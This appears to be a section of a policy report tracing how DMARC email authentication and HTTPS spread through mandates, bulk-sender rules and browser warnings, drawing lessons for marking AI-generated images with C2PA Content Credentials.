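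A reject policy serves much the same purpose as the public statement that Ozment and Schechter wanted Alice to make, but it works only if the bank has one and the receiver acts on it. In *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks*, Hu and Wang (2018) sent forged messages to their own accounts at 35 popular email services and found conditions under which forgeries reached the inbox at 33 of them. Forgeries were more likely to get through when the impersonated domain had no DMARC policy or a weak one. Only nine of the services had any visual warning for unverified mail. When the forger impersonated someone the victim already knew, or another user of the same service, 25 services displayed that person's photo, contact card or past emails.

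Hu and Wang also tested warnings in studies with 913 participants. The warnings reduced risky clicks, but less in a realistic phishing test than in a role-playing exercise.

### Honest mail that fails the checks

When a student forwards university mail to Gmail, SPF fails because the university's server is not on the original sender's list of permitted servers. A DKIM signature can survive forwarding if nobody alters the message, but mailing lists usually do, for instance by adding a footer with an unsubscribe link, and that invalidates the signature. If the list also puts its own domain on the envelope, SPF passes for that domain and not for the one in the From line. A legitimate post then fails DMARC, much as a forged message would. One administrator told Hu and colleagues that DKIM is so fragile that rewrapping the lines of a message can break a signature.

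This became a public problem in April 2014, when Yahoo published a reject policy for yahoo.com and AOL soon did the same for aol.com. Both companies wanted to stop spammers from forging their users' addresses. But when a mailing list passed on a Yahoo user's post, Gmail and other receivers that followed the policy refused it. List software often treats repeated refusals as a sign that a subscriber's address is dead, so some lists dropped subscribers whose addresses still worked. Many list operators responded by putting the list's own address in the From line, which passes the check but makes it harder to see who wrote the message.

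Engineers later designed a fix called Authenticated Received Chain (ARC). *SoK* (2018), a survey of email security, explains that the forwarder adds headers recording the results of earlier checks. The final receiver still has to decide whether to trust the forwarder. Google's rules for bulk mail avoid part of the problem by exempting forwarded and mailing-list messages from the alignment requirement.

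AI provenance marks have a similar weakness. A platform that resizes a picture and drops its metadata removes the Content Credentials, much as a mailing list can break a DKIM signature by altering the message. In both cases, the intermediary makes legitimate content look suspicious.

### Slow growth before the big receivers acted

Researchers have repeatedly scanned the DNS records of the million most popular domains since 2014. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck, 2023) collects the earlier results and adds a scan from May 2023. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) gives figures for 18 July 2026. The last column of the table gives the number of domains with a policy of quarantine or reject, where the scan reported it.

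| Date | List of a million domains | SPF record | DMARC record | DMARC at quarantine or reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Alexa | 37% | 0.5% | |
| 2015 | Alexa | 40–47% | about 1% | |
| October 2017 | Alexa | 45.0% (valid) | 4.6% (valid) | 1.0% |
| 2022 | Alexa | 54% | 11.9% | |
| May 2023 | Tranco | 60% | 22.6% | |
| July 2026 | Tranco | about 62% | about 46% | about 22% |

The 2015 figure is a range partly because one scan left out domains that don't receive mail. The lists also rank domains differently, so small changes from row to row mean little. In October 2017 only 0.6 percent of the million domains had a reject policy.

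Popular domains are also well ahead of the rest. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (Bayer, Nosyk and colleagues, 2022) found that, of about 247 million domains scanned in 2021, more than 60 percent had no SPF record and 97 percent had no DMARC record. Coverage was far higher from early on when measured by traffic. When only about 80,000 domains had DMARC policies that let Gmail reject forgeries, SPF already covered 89.1 percent of the mail arriving at Gmail, and 76.9 percent had DKIM signatures, according to Google figures reported by Firstpost. A few heavy senders account for most email, and they had already adopted the basic checks.

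A published record may also contain errors or authorize too many senders. Czybik and colleagues found errors in 2.9 percent of SPF records. The hosting company Bluehost, for example, recommended a record that required 14 DNS lookups when the standard allows ten, and 68,347 domains used it. About a third of domains with SPF authorized more than 100,000 internet addresses to send their mail, mostly because they had included the full list of a large provider. Lists that long make forgery easier, since an attacker may need access to only one authorized machine.

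Warning operators about faulty records helped only a little. Czybik and colleagues emailed 111,951 warnings, and two weeks later about 3 percent of the errors had gone. Bayer and colleagues describe a more successful campaign in which national computer emergency teams contacted banks and other owners of prominent domains, but the owners reconfigured only 23.2 percent of the domains.

The interviews by Hu and colleagues help explain why. They wrote to administrators at 4,000 popular domains and got nine replies, far too few to estimate how common any view is, but the nine had run mail systems. Of the eight services they could measure, seven checked incoming mail with all three protocols, while only three published both SPF and DMARC records. One administrator said, "I am not motivated to set up SPF", but wanted people who emailed the service's users to set it up. Publishing a record mostly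 protects other providers' users, and domains without one faced no penalty.

Setting up email authentication could also be awkward. Some administrators didn't control their organisation's DNS records and had to ask someone else to change them. At a large university, departments buy marketing tools that send email without telling central IT, so nobody has a full list of the servers that should pass. An administrator who forgets one risks losing legitimate mail. Another administrator faced the bootstrapping problem and was waiting to see whether enough others would adopt authentication.

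### The US government orders its agencies to adopt

In October 2017 the Department of Homeland Security issued a directive, *BOD 18-01* (CISA), to federal civilian agencies. It first required them to set a DMARC policy of at least "none", with an address for receiving reports that they could use to find problems. Within a year of the directive, they had to set "reject" on all their main domains and on every host that sent mail.

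Two security companies measured DMARC adoption at the October 2018 deadline, using different lists of domains. Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018) reports that the share of domains with DMARC records rose from about 18 to 85 percent, with 74 percent at reject. Proofpoint's *Federal DMARC Adoption Rates Increase Significantly to Address BOD 18-01 Deadline* reports a rise from 20 to 74 percent, with 60.5 percent of domains fully compliant. Both companies sell email security, but their counts are based on public records and both show a sharp rise. *The Coverage Gap* (2026), a later academic comparison of national policies, puts adoption at about 14 percent when the directive came out and over 91 percent within eighteen months.

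Part of the federal adoption of DMARC was easy, because an agency doesn't risk any of its own mail by setting a reject policy on a domain that doesn't send email. MediaPost's *Most Executive Branch Domains Now Employ DMARC* reported that, before the deadline, 66 percent of the federal domains already at reject were of this kind. Without an order, though, the owners of such domains have the least reason to act. At about the same time, 67 percent of Fortune 500 companies, which had no such order, had not published a DMARC policy.

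The directive was mandatory for organisations under one government's authority, and anyone could check their compliance in DNS. Private senders faced no equivalent requirement until the mailbox providers imposed one.

### The bulk-sender rule

In 2022 Google began requiring some form of authentication for all mail sent to Gmail addresses. Neil Kumaran, who managed Gmail's security products, reported in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (2023) that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users then fell by 75 percent. The same post, published in October 2023, announced a stricter rule for bulk senders. Yahoo planned similar requirements.

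Since February 2024, Google has applied stricter rules to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, mail from subdomains counts towards the total, and a domain that reaches the limit once remains a bulk sender permanently. Bulk senders must use both SPF and DKIM, and at least one must align with the domain in the From line. They also need a DMARC record, but a policy of "none" is enough. Marketing mail must have a one-click unsubscribe option, and senders must keep user-reported spam below 0.3 percent. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require all other senders to use either SPF or DKIM.

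Google introduced the penalties gradually. At first it returned temporary errors on a small portion of non-compliant mail. Each error gave the sender a code identifying the fault, and the message arrived late because sending servers normally try again. In April 2024 Google began rejecting some non-compliant mail outright, but it delayed enforcing the DMARC requirement until at least June. The gradual introduction gave organisations time to discover forgotten marketing tools before they lost many messages.

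Microsoft introduced rules for high-volume senders to Outlook in spring 2025, according to later advice for newsletter senders in Ville de Montréal's *Changes at Gmail and Yahoo starting from February 1st, 2024*. In November 2025 Google stepped up its own enforcement by temporarily or permanently rejecting more mail. The penalties still differ by fault. Mail that fails authentication or alignment can bounce or go to spam. For a missing DMARC record, Google's table of penalties lists only the loss of help with delivery problems, but a separate list of error codes includes one for slowing down such mail.

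### What the rule changed

The most quoted result is that unauthenticated mail to Gmail fell by 65 percent, or 265 billion messages, in 2024. Google's Kumaran gave these figures to the journalist Davey Winder, who published them in Forbes in October 2024, and mundo1phone's *Google Confirms New Gmail Security Boost For 2.5 Billion Users* (2024) reproduces the article. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* gives the same source. Kumaran also said that 50 percent more bulk senders had started following good security practice.

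The article doesn't explain how Google counted or which months it compared. If both numbers describe the same reduction, senders still sent Gmail users roughly 140 billion unauthenticated messages over the period. A reduction of 265 billion messages is large, but Gmail was already blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day in 2023, so it equals about 18 days of blocked mail.

The amount of unauthenticated mail measures authentication, and fraud may have changed by much less. Unauthenticated mail falls when an honest shop sets up DKIM, when a spammer gives up, and when a spammer sets up DKIM too. *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) gives a figure closer to harm. Gmail users reported 35 percent fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. But Wen, a Gmail product director, credited new security features, including AI models that detect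 scams, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the sender rule.

The evidence on published records is better, because outsiders can check it. DMARC had reached 22.6 percent of the top million domains by May 2023, months before Google announced the bulk-sender rule, so some of the later growth would probably have happened anyway. Czybik and colleagues thought recommendations from large email providers likely caused the earlier rise. But in Berezin's daily data, adoption visibly jumps around the 2024 rule. Valimail, a company that sells DMARC services, counted 2.5 million domains that added authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of that year. So many additions just as the deadline arrived are hard to explain without the rule.

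### Why senders stopped at "none"

By 18 July 2026, 458,467 of the top million domains published a DMARC record, but only 46.9 percent of those had a quarantine or reject policy that applied to all failing mail. The most common record in Berezin's scan is the bare minimum, a version tag followed by "p=none". Exactly that text appears on 58,064 domains, and another 32,682 omit only the final semicolon. Together they make up about a fifth of all DMARC records. These records include no address for reports, so domain owners can't use them to learn which legitimate messages are failing or who is forging the domain.

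Smaller organisations don't seem to do better. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) examined 129 organisations in March 2026 and found that 29 percent had no DMARC record and 31 percent had one set to "none", leaving 60 percent open to impersonation.

DMARC enforcement has grown a great deal since 2017. Hu and Wang's scan that year found about 10,000 domains at quarantine or reject, 22 percent of those with valid DMARC. The 2026 scan implies about 215,000. But there is little sign that the bulk-sender rule made publishers stricter on average. Bayer and colleagues had already found 48 percent of DMARC domains at quarantine or reject in 2021, in a much broader sample, and the enforcing share fell by 0.44 percentage points in the month before Berezin's July snapshot.

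The rule gives senders a strong reason to publish a "none" policy and almost no reason to go further. Adding the record takes one line of text. Moving safely to "reject" means reading reports for weeks or months, tracing every newsletter tool and payment system that sends in the organisation's name, and getting each one to authenticate. If the administrator misses one, receivers may reject legitimate mail such as invoices. The organisation gets some protection for its own name, but much of the benefit goes to strangers who would otherwise have received forgeries. In the threshold model, the penalty *g* disappears once the sender publishes the weakest policy, although most of the work and risk comes later.

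dmarcian's *The Rise of DMARC Adoption* (2024) observed that the vast majority of domains from the 2024 surge had stayed at "none", and predicted that they would remain there until Google or Yahoo asked for more. dmarcian sells help with stricter policies, so it has an interest in that view, but Berezin's scan nearly two years later supports it. The federal agencies support it too. Their directive demanded reject, and in Fortra's count 87 percent of the federal domains with a DMARC record had reached it by the deadline. Sweden's domain registrars likewise did the steps they were paid for and often neglected the rest.

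DMARC records set to "none" still have some use, because the bulk senders that publish them also had to set up SPF and DKIM, and Gmail can use those results when it filters mail. But when a message fails DMARC, Google generally applies the policy that the domain has published. If a bank's policy is "none", Gmail therefore has to rely on its other filters to stop an invoice forged in the bank's name. A marking rule for AI content could have the same weakness if it required generators to attach a mark but required nothing of the platforms that receive unmarked files.

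Google could require a DMARC policy of quarantine or reject, and the federal experience suggests that most bulk senders would comply. This would be riskier than the current rule, because mailing lists would again cause trouble and mistakes would keep mail that now gets through from reaching inboxes. Google has described a narrower change as likely, in which senders would eventually have to align both SPF and DKIM with the From line instead of only one.

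### Spammers with valid signatures

A spammer can satisfy every technical part of the rule. Bayer and colleagues found that the vast majority of domains used for spam had been registered for that purpose, so the spammers controlled the DNS and could publish correct SPF, DKIM and DMARC records. The fraudster with the forged invoice could register a misspelling of the bank's name and send the invoice from that domain. It would pass DMARC even if the bank had a reject policy, because the From line would correctly show the misspelled domain.

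Impersonating a colleague or supplier is lucrative. Bayer and colleagues cite an FBI estimate that such scams cost businesses and individuals more than $1.8 billion in 2020. Strict DMARC policies stop scammers from using a company's exact address, which is the hardest forgery for a recipient to spot, but not from using a similar one. They also do not affect the extortion and fake celebrity messages that Wen described, which can work without a forged domain.

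Authentication still makes spammers easier to deal with. Once a provider knows which domain sent a message, it can track that domain's behaviour and penalise abuse. Google's spam limit depends on authentication, because the company can measure complaints against a domain only if it can tell that the domain sent the mail. A spammer can start again with a new domain, so Google also puts new bulk senders on a faster enforcement schedule. Similarly, a signature on a photograph would show who vouched for it, but an editor would still have to decide whether to trust that person.

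### Small operators and the source of the rule's force

In 2016, 44.6 percent of the popular domains that receive email ran their own mail servers. By July 2026, only 22.4 percent did. The decline began long before the 2024 bulk-sender rule, and hosted email is convenient for many other reasons, so the rule should not be blamed for it. But small operators do struggle to get their mail accepted. Sean Kamath, who runs two servers for his family, commented under Berezin's article that Gmail usually puts his mail in the spam folder and that Hotmail says he is on a block list. He had considered a quarantine policy, but feared it would make things worse and had no time to process the reports. He sends far fewer than 5,000 messages a day, so the extra DMARC requirement doesn't apply to him, and his trouble comes from filters that small senders have little power to influence.

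Google and Microsoft now receive much of the mail that used to go to independent servers. Google Workspace, Google's paid service for organisations, receives mail for 21.8 percent of the domains in Berezin's sample that accept email, and Microsoft 365 receives it for 16.8 percent. The next named provider has 1.9 percent. Another researcher put the two companies' share at about 24 percent in 2019, using slightly different methods.

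That 38.6 percent shows how much power the two companies could use over business mail, but the bulk-sender rule applies to mail sent to personal Gmail accounts, not Workspace accounts. Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users, according to Wen, and a shop that can't reach them loses a large part of its customers. Hu and Wang found similar concentration among personal addresses years earlier. The 35 services they tested accounted for about two thirds of the 152 million addresses in a leaked Adobe customer database.

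The administrators who saw no penalty for staying out in 2017 were right at the time, because no receiver had yet required bulk senders to authenticate or lose access to its users. Google could impose that requirement because a business can't persuade its customers to change email provider just to receive a newsletter. Concentrating so many mailboxes in a few providers also means that their mistakes do more damage. Berezin notes that a filtering change at Google or Microsoft now affects more than a third of popular domains at once, and a sender whose message is refused has no other route to the same mailbox.

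## HTTPS from 1994 to Chrome's default warning in 2026

Browser makers can pressure websites much as Google can pressure bulk senders, because a website can reach its visitors only through a browser. They took a long time to do so. Netscape, which made one of the first popular browsers, introduced HTTPS in 1994, mainly to protect payments and passwords. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019), a paper by the team behind a free certificate service, reports that 55 to 70 percent of page loads still did not use HTTPS in 2015.

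### What HTTPS protects

With plain HTTP, a page travels as readable text through every network between the website and the visitor. Anyone who controls one of those networks, such as the owner of a café's wifi, can read or change the page. Internet providers have inserted advertisements into other people's pages this way, and network equipment has inserted malicious code.

HTTPS encrypts traffic between the browser and the server, detects any change made to it in transit, and confirms that the server belongs to the domain in the address bar. This last check relies on a certificate, a signed file that links the domain name to the server's public key. A certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust, issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain. When a browser connects, the server sends the certificate, and the browser checks it before requesting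 the page.

Even with HTTPS, an eavesdropper can often see which site someone is visiting and roughly how much data they exchange with it. HTTPS also doesn't protect visitors from a flaw in the website itself, such as a comment box that lets a stranger add malicious code to the page.

### Why most sites went without it

Email senders gained little from signing until receivers checked signatures, but a website that switched on HTTPS protected its visitors the same day, whatever other sites did. This was possible because every major browser and web server had supported HTTPS for many years (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, 2018, *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*). The website's owner paid for it, though most of the benefit went to visitors.

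In 2015 the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 for a one-year certificate covering a single domain name. Installation was often a bigger obstacle than the price. Aas and colleagues describe administrators generating keys with obscure commands, proving by hand that they controlled the domain, sometimes waiting days for the certificate, and then working out how to configure the server. They had to repeat this every year or so, and about 20 percent of certificates expired before being renewed. Browsers warn visitors away from a site with an expired certificate, so an owner who adopted HTTPS and forgot to renew could end up worse off than one who never adopted it.

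Moving a site to HTTPS could also break it, because browsers stop an HTTPS page from loading scripts over plain HTTP. A newspaper might therefore have to wait until its advertising suppliers had moved too.

The security researcher Troy Hunt (2018) recalls in *Today, Chrome Takes Another Step Forward in Addressing the Design Flaw* that banks could handle all this. A gardening blogger who took no payments and asked for no passwords had little reason to try.

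### Counting page loads and counting sites

In *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (2017), Felt, Barnes and colleagues tried to measure how much of the web used HTTPS. They worked for Google, Mozilla and Cisco, so they could combine website scans with usage counts from Chrome and Firefox.

The share of page loads that use HTTPS depends partly on how people browse. In the researchers' example, Alice searches on Google, which uses HTTPS, and opens nine results without HTTPS in separate tabs, so one of her ten page loads is secure. Bob opens the same nine results in a single window and goes back to Google after each one, so half of his page loads are secure. To get around this, the researchers also measured how long people kept each page in view. The table gives some of their results for February 2017.

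| Measure | Share with HTTPS | Share with HTTPS by default |
|---|---|---|
| Page loads, Chrome on Windows, United States | 63% | |
| Viewing time, Chrome on Windows, United States | 76% | |
| Page loads, Chrome on Windows, Japan | 36% | |
| Page loads, Chrome on Windows, South Korea | 29% | |
| 100 most popular sites worldwide | 87% | 23% |
| Million most popular sites | 40% | 10% |
| All internet hosts that answered a scan | 10% | |

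"By default" means that the site sends visitors to the secure version even if they ask for the insecure one.

The share of page loads using HTTPS was higher than the share of sites supporting it because people spend most of their time on a few large sites, which had moved first. Support was lower among less popular sites, falling from 87 percent of the top 100 to 60 percent of the top 10,000 and 40 percent of the top million. Chrome on Android loaded a smaller share of pages over HTTPS than Chrome on desktop computers, probably because phone users open Facebook and Google Search in apps, so small sites make up more of their browser use.

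A gatekeeper can therefore greatly raise the share of page loads that use HTTPS by persuading a few hundred companies. But nobody can persuade the owners of small sites one at a time. Felt and colleagues thought change there would have to come through hosting companies and software makers that could upgrade many sites at once. Without such a breakthrough, they expected widespread adoption among smaller sites to take five more years.

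### From search ranking to "Not secure"

Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance led many large technology companies to encrypt more of their traffic. In August 2014, Google began ranking HTTPS sites slightly higher in its search results, calling this "a very lightweight signal". The same year, Cloudflare began offering free HTTPS to the sites it serves.

Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015. Groups at Mozilla, the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had set it up to issue free certificates automatically. Software on the web server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt responds with a task that only someone in control of the domain can do, usually placing a particular file on the site. Let's Encrypt then fetches the file and issues the certificate. Its certificates last only 90 days, partly to encourage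 site owners to automate renewal.

Browser makers then began to reserve useful features for HTTPS. In April 2016 Chrome stopped letting sites without HTTPS request a visitor's location. Service Workers, which let a site run code in the background, also required it. Google wrote on its Chromium Blog (2016) that such features were too powerful for insecure pages, and that a careful move to HTTPS need not harm a site's search ranking. The retailer Wayfair had moved with no meaningful loss of traffic from Google.

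The "Not secure" labels came in steps. In January 2017, Chrome and Firefox started flagging insecure pages that asked for passwords or card numbers. In October 2017, Chrome extended the label to insecure pages where a visitor typed anything into a form, and in March 2018, Safari on iPhones began flagging insecure login forms. On 24 July 2018, Chrome labeled every page without HTTPS. Google wanted to inform users and to provide "motivation to that site's owner", according to its *Say "yes" to HTTPS*. The day before the July change, 542,000 of the million most popular sites still didn't send visitors to a secure version, according to The Register's *Google Chrome* (2018).

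The researcher Scott Helme scanned the top million sites every six months during this period. The table shows the share that redirected visitors to HTTPS in each scan and the main changes since the previous one. Helme's method gives higher figures than Felt and colleagues' scan, so the two series aren't directly comparable.

| Scan | Sites redirecting to HTTPS | Gain in points | Changes since the previous scan |
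|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | 6.7% | | |
| February 2016 | 9.4% | 2.7 | Let's Encrypt opens |
| August 2016 | 13.8% | 4.4 | Chrome restricts location requests to HTTPS |
| February 2017 | 20.0% | 6.2 | First labels, on password and card pages |
| August 2017 | 30.8% | 10.8 | |
| February 2018 | 38.4% | 7.6 | Chrome labels pages where visitors type |
| August 2018 | 51.8% | 13.4 | Safari labels login forms; Chrome labels all HTTP pages |

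The HTTPS share of page visits started higher in Chrome's own data, at 30 to 45 percent in 2015, depending on the type of device. By February 2018 it had passed 68 percent on Android and Windows, according to TechSpot's *Chrome 68 will label all HTTP sites as 'not secure'*. It reached 95 to 99 percent around 2020 and has barely moved since.

### How much of this the browsers caused

The labels can't have started the rise in HTTPS adoption, although adoption was rising fastest when they arrived. The share of top sites redirecting to HTTPS tripled between August 2015 and February 2017, and the first labels appeared only in the last weeks of that period. In a 2016 post, *The Encrypted Web Is Coming*, Helme put growth at about one percentage point every four months before Let's Encrypt opened and about one point a month afterwards.

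It is harder to say how much the labels added later. The largest gain in the table, 13.4 points, came in the six months after Google announced that Chrome would label all HTTP pages, which fits the idea that site owners hurried to avoid the label. But the growth rate did not clearly increase. The share grew by 40 to 47 percent every half-year up to February 2017 and by 25 to 54 percent every half-year after that. Nobody knows how the share would have grown without the labels, so their effect can't be isolated. Half-yearly scans are also too infrequent to show a jump like the one in the daily email data around Google's 2024 deadline.

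Mirian and colleagues came closest to separating the causes. They scanned the top million sites on 31 August 2017 and looked for traits that went with HTTPS. A site's age and the date of its last update had very little to do with whether it used HTTPS, but its hosting company mattered a great deal. Among sites outside the top 10,000, 81 percent of those on Cloudflare had working HTTPS, compared with 49 percent on the French host OVH, 24 percent on GoDaddy and 25 percent of those that ran their own servers.

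The researchers then opened accounts with eight of the popular providers and set up sites as an ordinary customer would. Cloudflare and OVH turned HTTPS on automatically for free. GoDaddy didn't offer it at all on its cheapest website builder, and charged $75 for a certificate on one of its other plans. Chrome showed the same labels on every host's sites, so the labels alone can't explain such large differences.

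A free tool that worked with Let's Encrypt largely automated HTTPS setup on certain popular server programs, yet sites using those programs were no more likely than other sites to have HTTPS. The tool, which site owners had to find and run themselves, seems to have done much less to spread HTTPS than hosts that set it up without being asked.

These are correlations, and owners who care about security may have chosen Cloudflare for that reason. The scan also took place almost a year before Chrome labeled all HTTP pages. Hosts may have made HTTPS automatic because they expected the labels, in which case browsers deserve some of the credit.

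Early Let's Encrypt data also suggest that a few hosting companies acted on behalf of many customers, as the Swedish and Dutch domain registrars did. Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues (2016) found in *No domain left behind* that OVH, Shopify and the company behind WordPress.com accounted for 47 percent of all domains with Let's Encrypt certificates after the service's first year. Most certificates went to sites on cheap shared servers, whose owners would have been among the last to buy one.

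Free certificates can't directly account for much of the growth in HTTPS page loads. Let's Encrypt's parent organisation, ISRG (2019), claimed a "pivotal role" in the rise of HTTPS from 39 to more than 80 percent of page loads. But Aas and colleagues (2019) found that Let's Encrypt certificates protected less than 4 percent of new secure connections in a test version of Firefox. No site in the top 100 had used one until July 2019. The large sites that produced most of the page loads bought certificates elsewhere. Felt and colleagues, who worked on the browsers, credited public demand and the new HTTPS-only features for these sites' move to HTTPS, but this was an informed judgement that they did not test.

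Nobody can now separate the effect of the browsers' warning labels from that of other efforts to spread HTTPS. No browser maker withheld the labels from some sites or countries for comparison, and the same organisations were promoting HTTPS in several ways at once. Mozilla, for example, put warnings in Firefox while helping to found Let's Encrypt. When Helme's count passed 50 percent, Infosecurity Magazine's *Over 50% of Top Global Sites Now on HTTPS* gave part of the credit to Let's Encrypt, while Help Net Security's *Half of Alexa Top 1 Million sites now use HTTPS* gave part of it to Google. Hunt's *Life Is About to Get Harder for Websites Without HTTPS* reports that the airline Qantas secured its site soon after browsers began to flag it, but individual cases like this don't show how sites in general responded.

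Most plausibly, browser labels and free certificates influenced different site owners. A label embarrasses an airline, which has staff who can fix the problem. For small sites, the labels would probably have achieved little if HTTPS had still required $178 and an afternoon of work. In the threshold model's terms, free certificates lowered the cost of adopting at about the time browsers raised the penalty for not adopting.

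### Asking before the connection

Wider HTTPS adoption couldn't fix some weaknesses of the "Not secure" label. DeBlasio and colleagues explain that people often overlook the label and that it appears only after the browser has connected, when an attacker may already have done the damage. On some visits it never appears. If someone types example.com, the browser may contact the site over HTTP and be redirected to a secure page within a fraction of a second, so the visitor sees only the secure page. An attacker on the network could still have answered the first request and sent the browser elsewhere.

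Chrome tries HTTPS first. If a public site doesn't support it, Chrome asks the user for permission before connecting over HTTP. Google offered this as an option in 2022, turned it on in spring 2026 for more than a billion users who had chosen extra protection, and made it the default in October.

Chrome could not have warned users by default in 2015, because more than half of all page loads would have been insecure and almost every warning would have been a false alarm of the kind Trammell described. Felt and colleagues had the same worry in 2017. They advised browser makers to check each country separately, because a warning tolerable in the United States might have appeared constantly in South Korea.

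By 2025 HTTPS coverage was high enough that Chrome could warn users about insecure sites without interrupting most of them often. Only about one navigation in 50 was insecure, and Chrome reduced the number of warnings further by remembering the user's choice for each site and not asking again unless the user had stayed away for at least two weeks. Thompson and colleagues tried the default warning on a small percentage of users before committing to it. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95 percent saw fewer than three. Since the full launch, nearly 95 percent of desktop users see no warnings in a given week, according to *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026).

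#### The exemption for private addresses

Chrome doesn't warn users about private addresses, such as 192.168.0.1, which many people type to reach their home router. These were the largest source of insecure navigations. Excluding them raises the 2025 figure for HTTPS coverage from 84 to nearly 97 percent on Linux and from 95 to 98 percent on Windows.

The owners of these devices can't easily comply. Millions of routers share the address 192.168.0.1, so no certificate authority can confirm who controls it. The danger is also smaller, because an attacker has to be on the same local network. A warning would have annoyed people without giving them anything useful to do.

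The exemption is safe because Chrome can identify a private address from the address itself, and a public website can't fake one. Exemptions for AI marking would be harder to police. A platform that required signed photographs might want to exempt people whose cameras can't sign them, but anyone with a fake picture could say it came from an old camera.

#### Why the last few percent matter

An attacker on the network needs only one insecure navigation to take over the connection and send the browser to a malicious page. If someone opens 100 pages a day and each has a 2 percent chance of being insecure, the chance of opening at least one insecure page is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. So even when HTTPS covers 98 percent of navigations, most such people are exposed at some point in the day, although they are harmed only if an attacker is present at that moment.

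Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies responsible for the most insecure navigations and found that many had not refused to adopt HTTPS but had never given it attention, even though the move wasn't especially hard for them. Some used HTTP only for an instant redirect that visitors never saw. According to Chromium's *Ask-before-HTTP adoption guide*, every step in a chain of redirects now has to use HTTPS, because several insecure steps can produce several warnings. The plateau after 2020 suggests that these companies would have kept using HTTP for years if nobody had made the problem visible.

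### Phishing sites and the padlock

A certificate shows that a site's operator controls the domain name, not that the operator is honest. The fraudster whose misspelled bank domain could pass DMARC can also get a certificate for it in minutes. By 2019, more than half of phishing sites used HTTPS by some measures, as Aas and colleagues acknowledge, and many got their certificates from Let's Encrypt.

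Some critics wanted certificate authorities to refuse such sites. Let's Encrypt checked applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites for a time, but gave up. Its team argued that an authority checks a domain only when it issues or renews a certificate, while the content can change within the hour. An authority would also have to cut off the whole domain, so one infected advertisement could take down a major news site. Browsers can block a single page, and Chrome already warns users about pages on Google's list.

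Stricter certificates didn't solve the problem either. Certificate authorities sold a more expensive kind that required checking company records, but users didn't notice the difference, and browsers stopped displaying it.

The padlock added to the problem, because users could take it as a sign that the site itself was trustworthy. Browsers had displayed it for years to reward sites that adopted HTTPS, and Chrome had added the word "Secure". Once most sites had HTTPS, the padlock did little to distinguish one from another, and phishing sites had it too. Böck reported in *Chrome Now Says Not Secure for HTTP Webpages* in 2018 that Google planned to remove these positive signs eventually. In 2023 Chrome replaced the padlock with a neutral settings icon, because many people still believed the padlock meant a site was trustworthy.

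Browsers went from marking the sites that had HTTPS to marking those that lacked it. The switch makes sense only when coverage is high enough that a site without HTTPS is unusual. If a platform displayed Content Credentials as a badge, viewers could misread it the way users misread the padlock.

### One company's rules for the web

Google ranked HTTPS sites higher in its search engine, warned Chrome users about other sites and published the statistics that measured the result. Site owners had no say. Many ran simple pages that collected no data, and they objected that a warning about their site was misleading and that switching to HTTPS was pointless work.

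Hunt answered both complaints in a guest post for Cloudflare. Even if a site collects nothing, an attacker can alter its pages on their way to the visitor to change the settings of a vulnerable router, show a fake login form or make the visitor's browser join an attack on another site. This harms the visitor, though the site's owner may lose nothing, and for a simple site the fix could take five minutes. Hunt also pointed out that Google wasn't acting alone, since Firefox and Safari had introduced their own warnings. The EFF, which was not neutral because it had helped found Let's Encrypt, also supported the labels and wanted other browsers to follow.

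This is a good defence of the rule but a weaker one of how the rule was made, which still depended on a few browser makers agreeing with one another. The defence is weaker still for the 2026 permission prompt, because Chrome is the first browser to turn the prompt on by default for everyone and Google can only hope that others will follow. Users can at least click through the prompt or switch it off.

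Google used the same power again on 3 December 2026, when *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome intends to stop trusting certificate authorities' ECDSA P-256 keys, a common type, from 15 March 2027. The change is part of a faster move towards cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. A website whose certificate depends on such a key will need a new certificate from an authority that uses a different type of key. If it doesn't get one in time, Chrome will show visitors a full-page warning. Google encourages sites to replace their own P-256 keys but doesn't require it.

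Sites without HTTPS had more than nine years between the first labels and the default prompt, while HTTPS sites that use an authority with affected keys have 102 days. Google can move this quickly because it has to deal with far fewer parties. It says it has contacted all of the affected authorities, and they and the hosting companies can replace certificates in bulk. A site that renews automatically every 90 days may need to do nothing if its authority changes keys early enough. An owner who installed a certificate by hand may not learn of the deadline until a visitor reports the warning.

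## Audits of AI marking and labeling

Nobody knows what share of AI-made pictures are marked, because an unmarked one is just another image file. HTTPS use is easier to measure because Google can count page visits in its own browser. To test marking and labeling, auditors make pictures themselves, then inspect each file for a mark or post it on a social platform to see whether a label appears. Audits from 2025 and 2026 found large gaps in both, many of them at companies that had promised to take part.

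### How a C2PA manifest is made and lost

When someone asks ChatGPT for a picture, OpenAI's software generates it and then writes statements about it, such as which tool made it and when. The C2PA standard calls these assertions. The software also computes a hash, a short code derived from the image data that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. As C2PA's *Content Credentials* specifies, the software wraps the assertions in a "claim" and signs the claim with a private key. The assertions, claim and signature make up the manifest, which is usually stored inside the image file.

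To check a picture, software recomputes its hash, compares it with the one in the manifest, verifies the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers. OpenAI's *Content provenance* gives four possible results: trusted, valid, invalid and not present. Even a trusted manifest shows only who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, not whether the picture is true.

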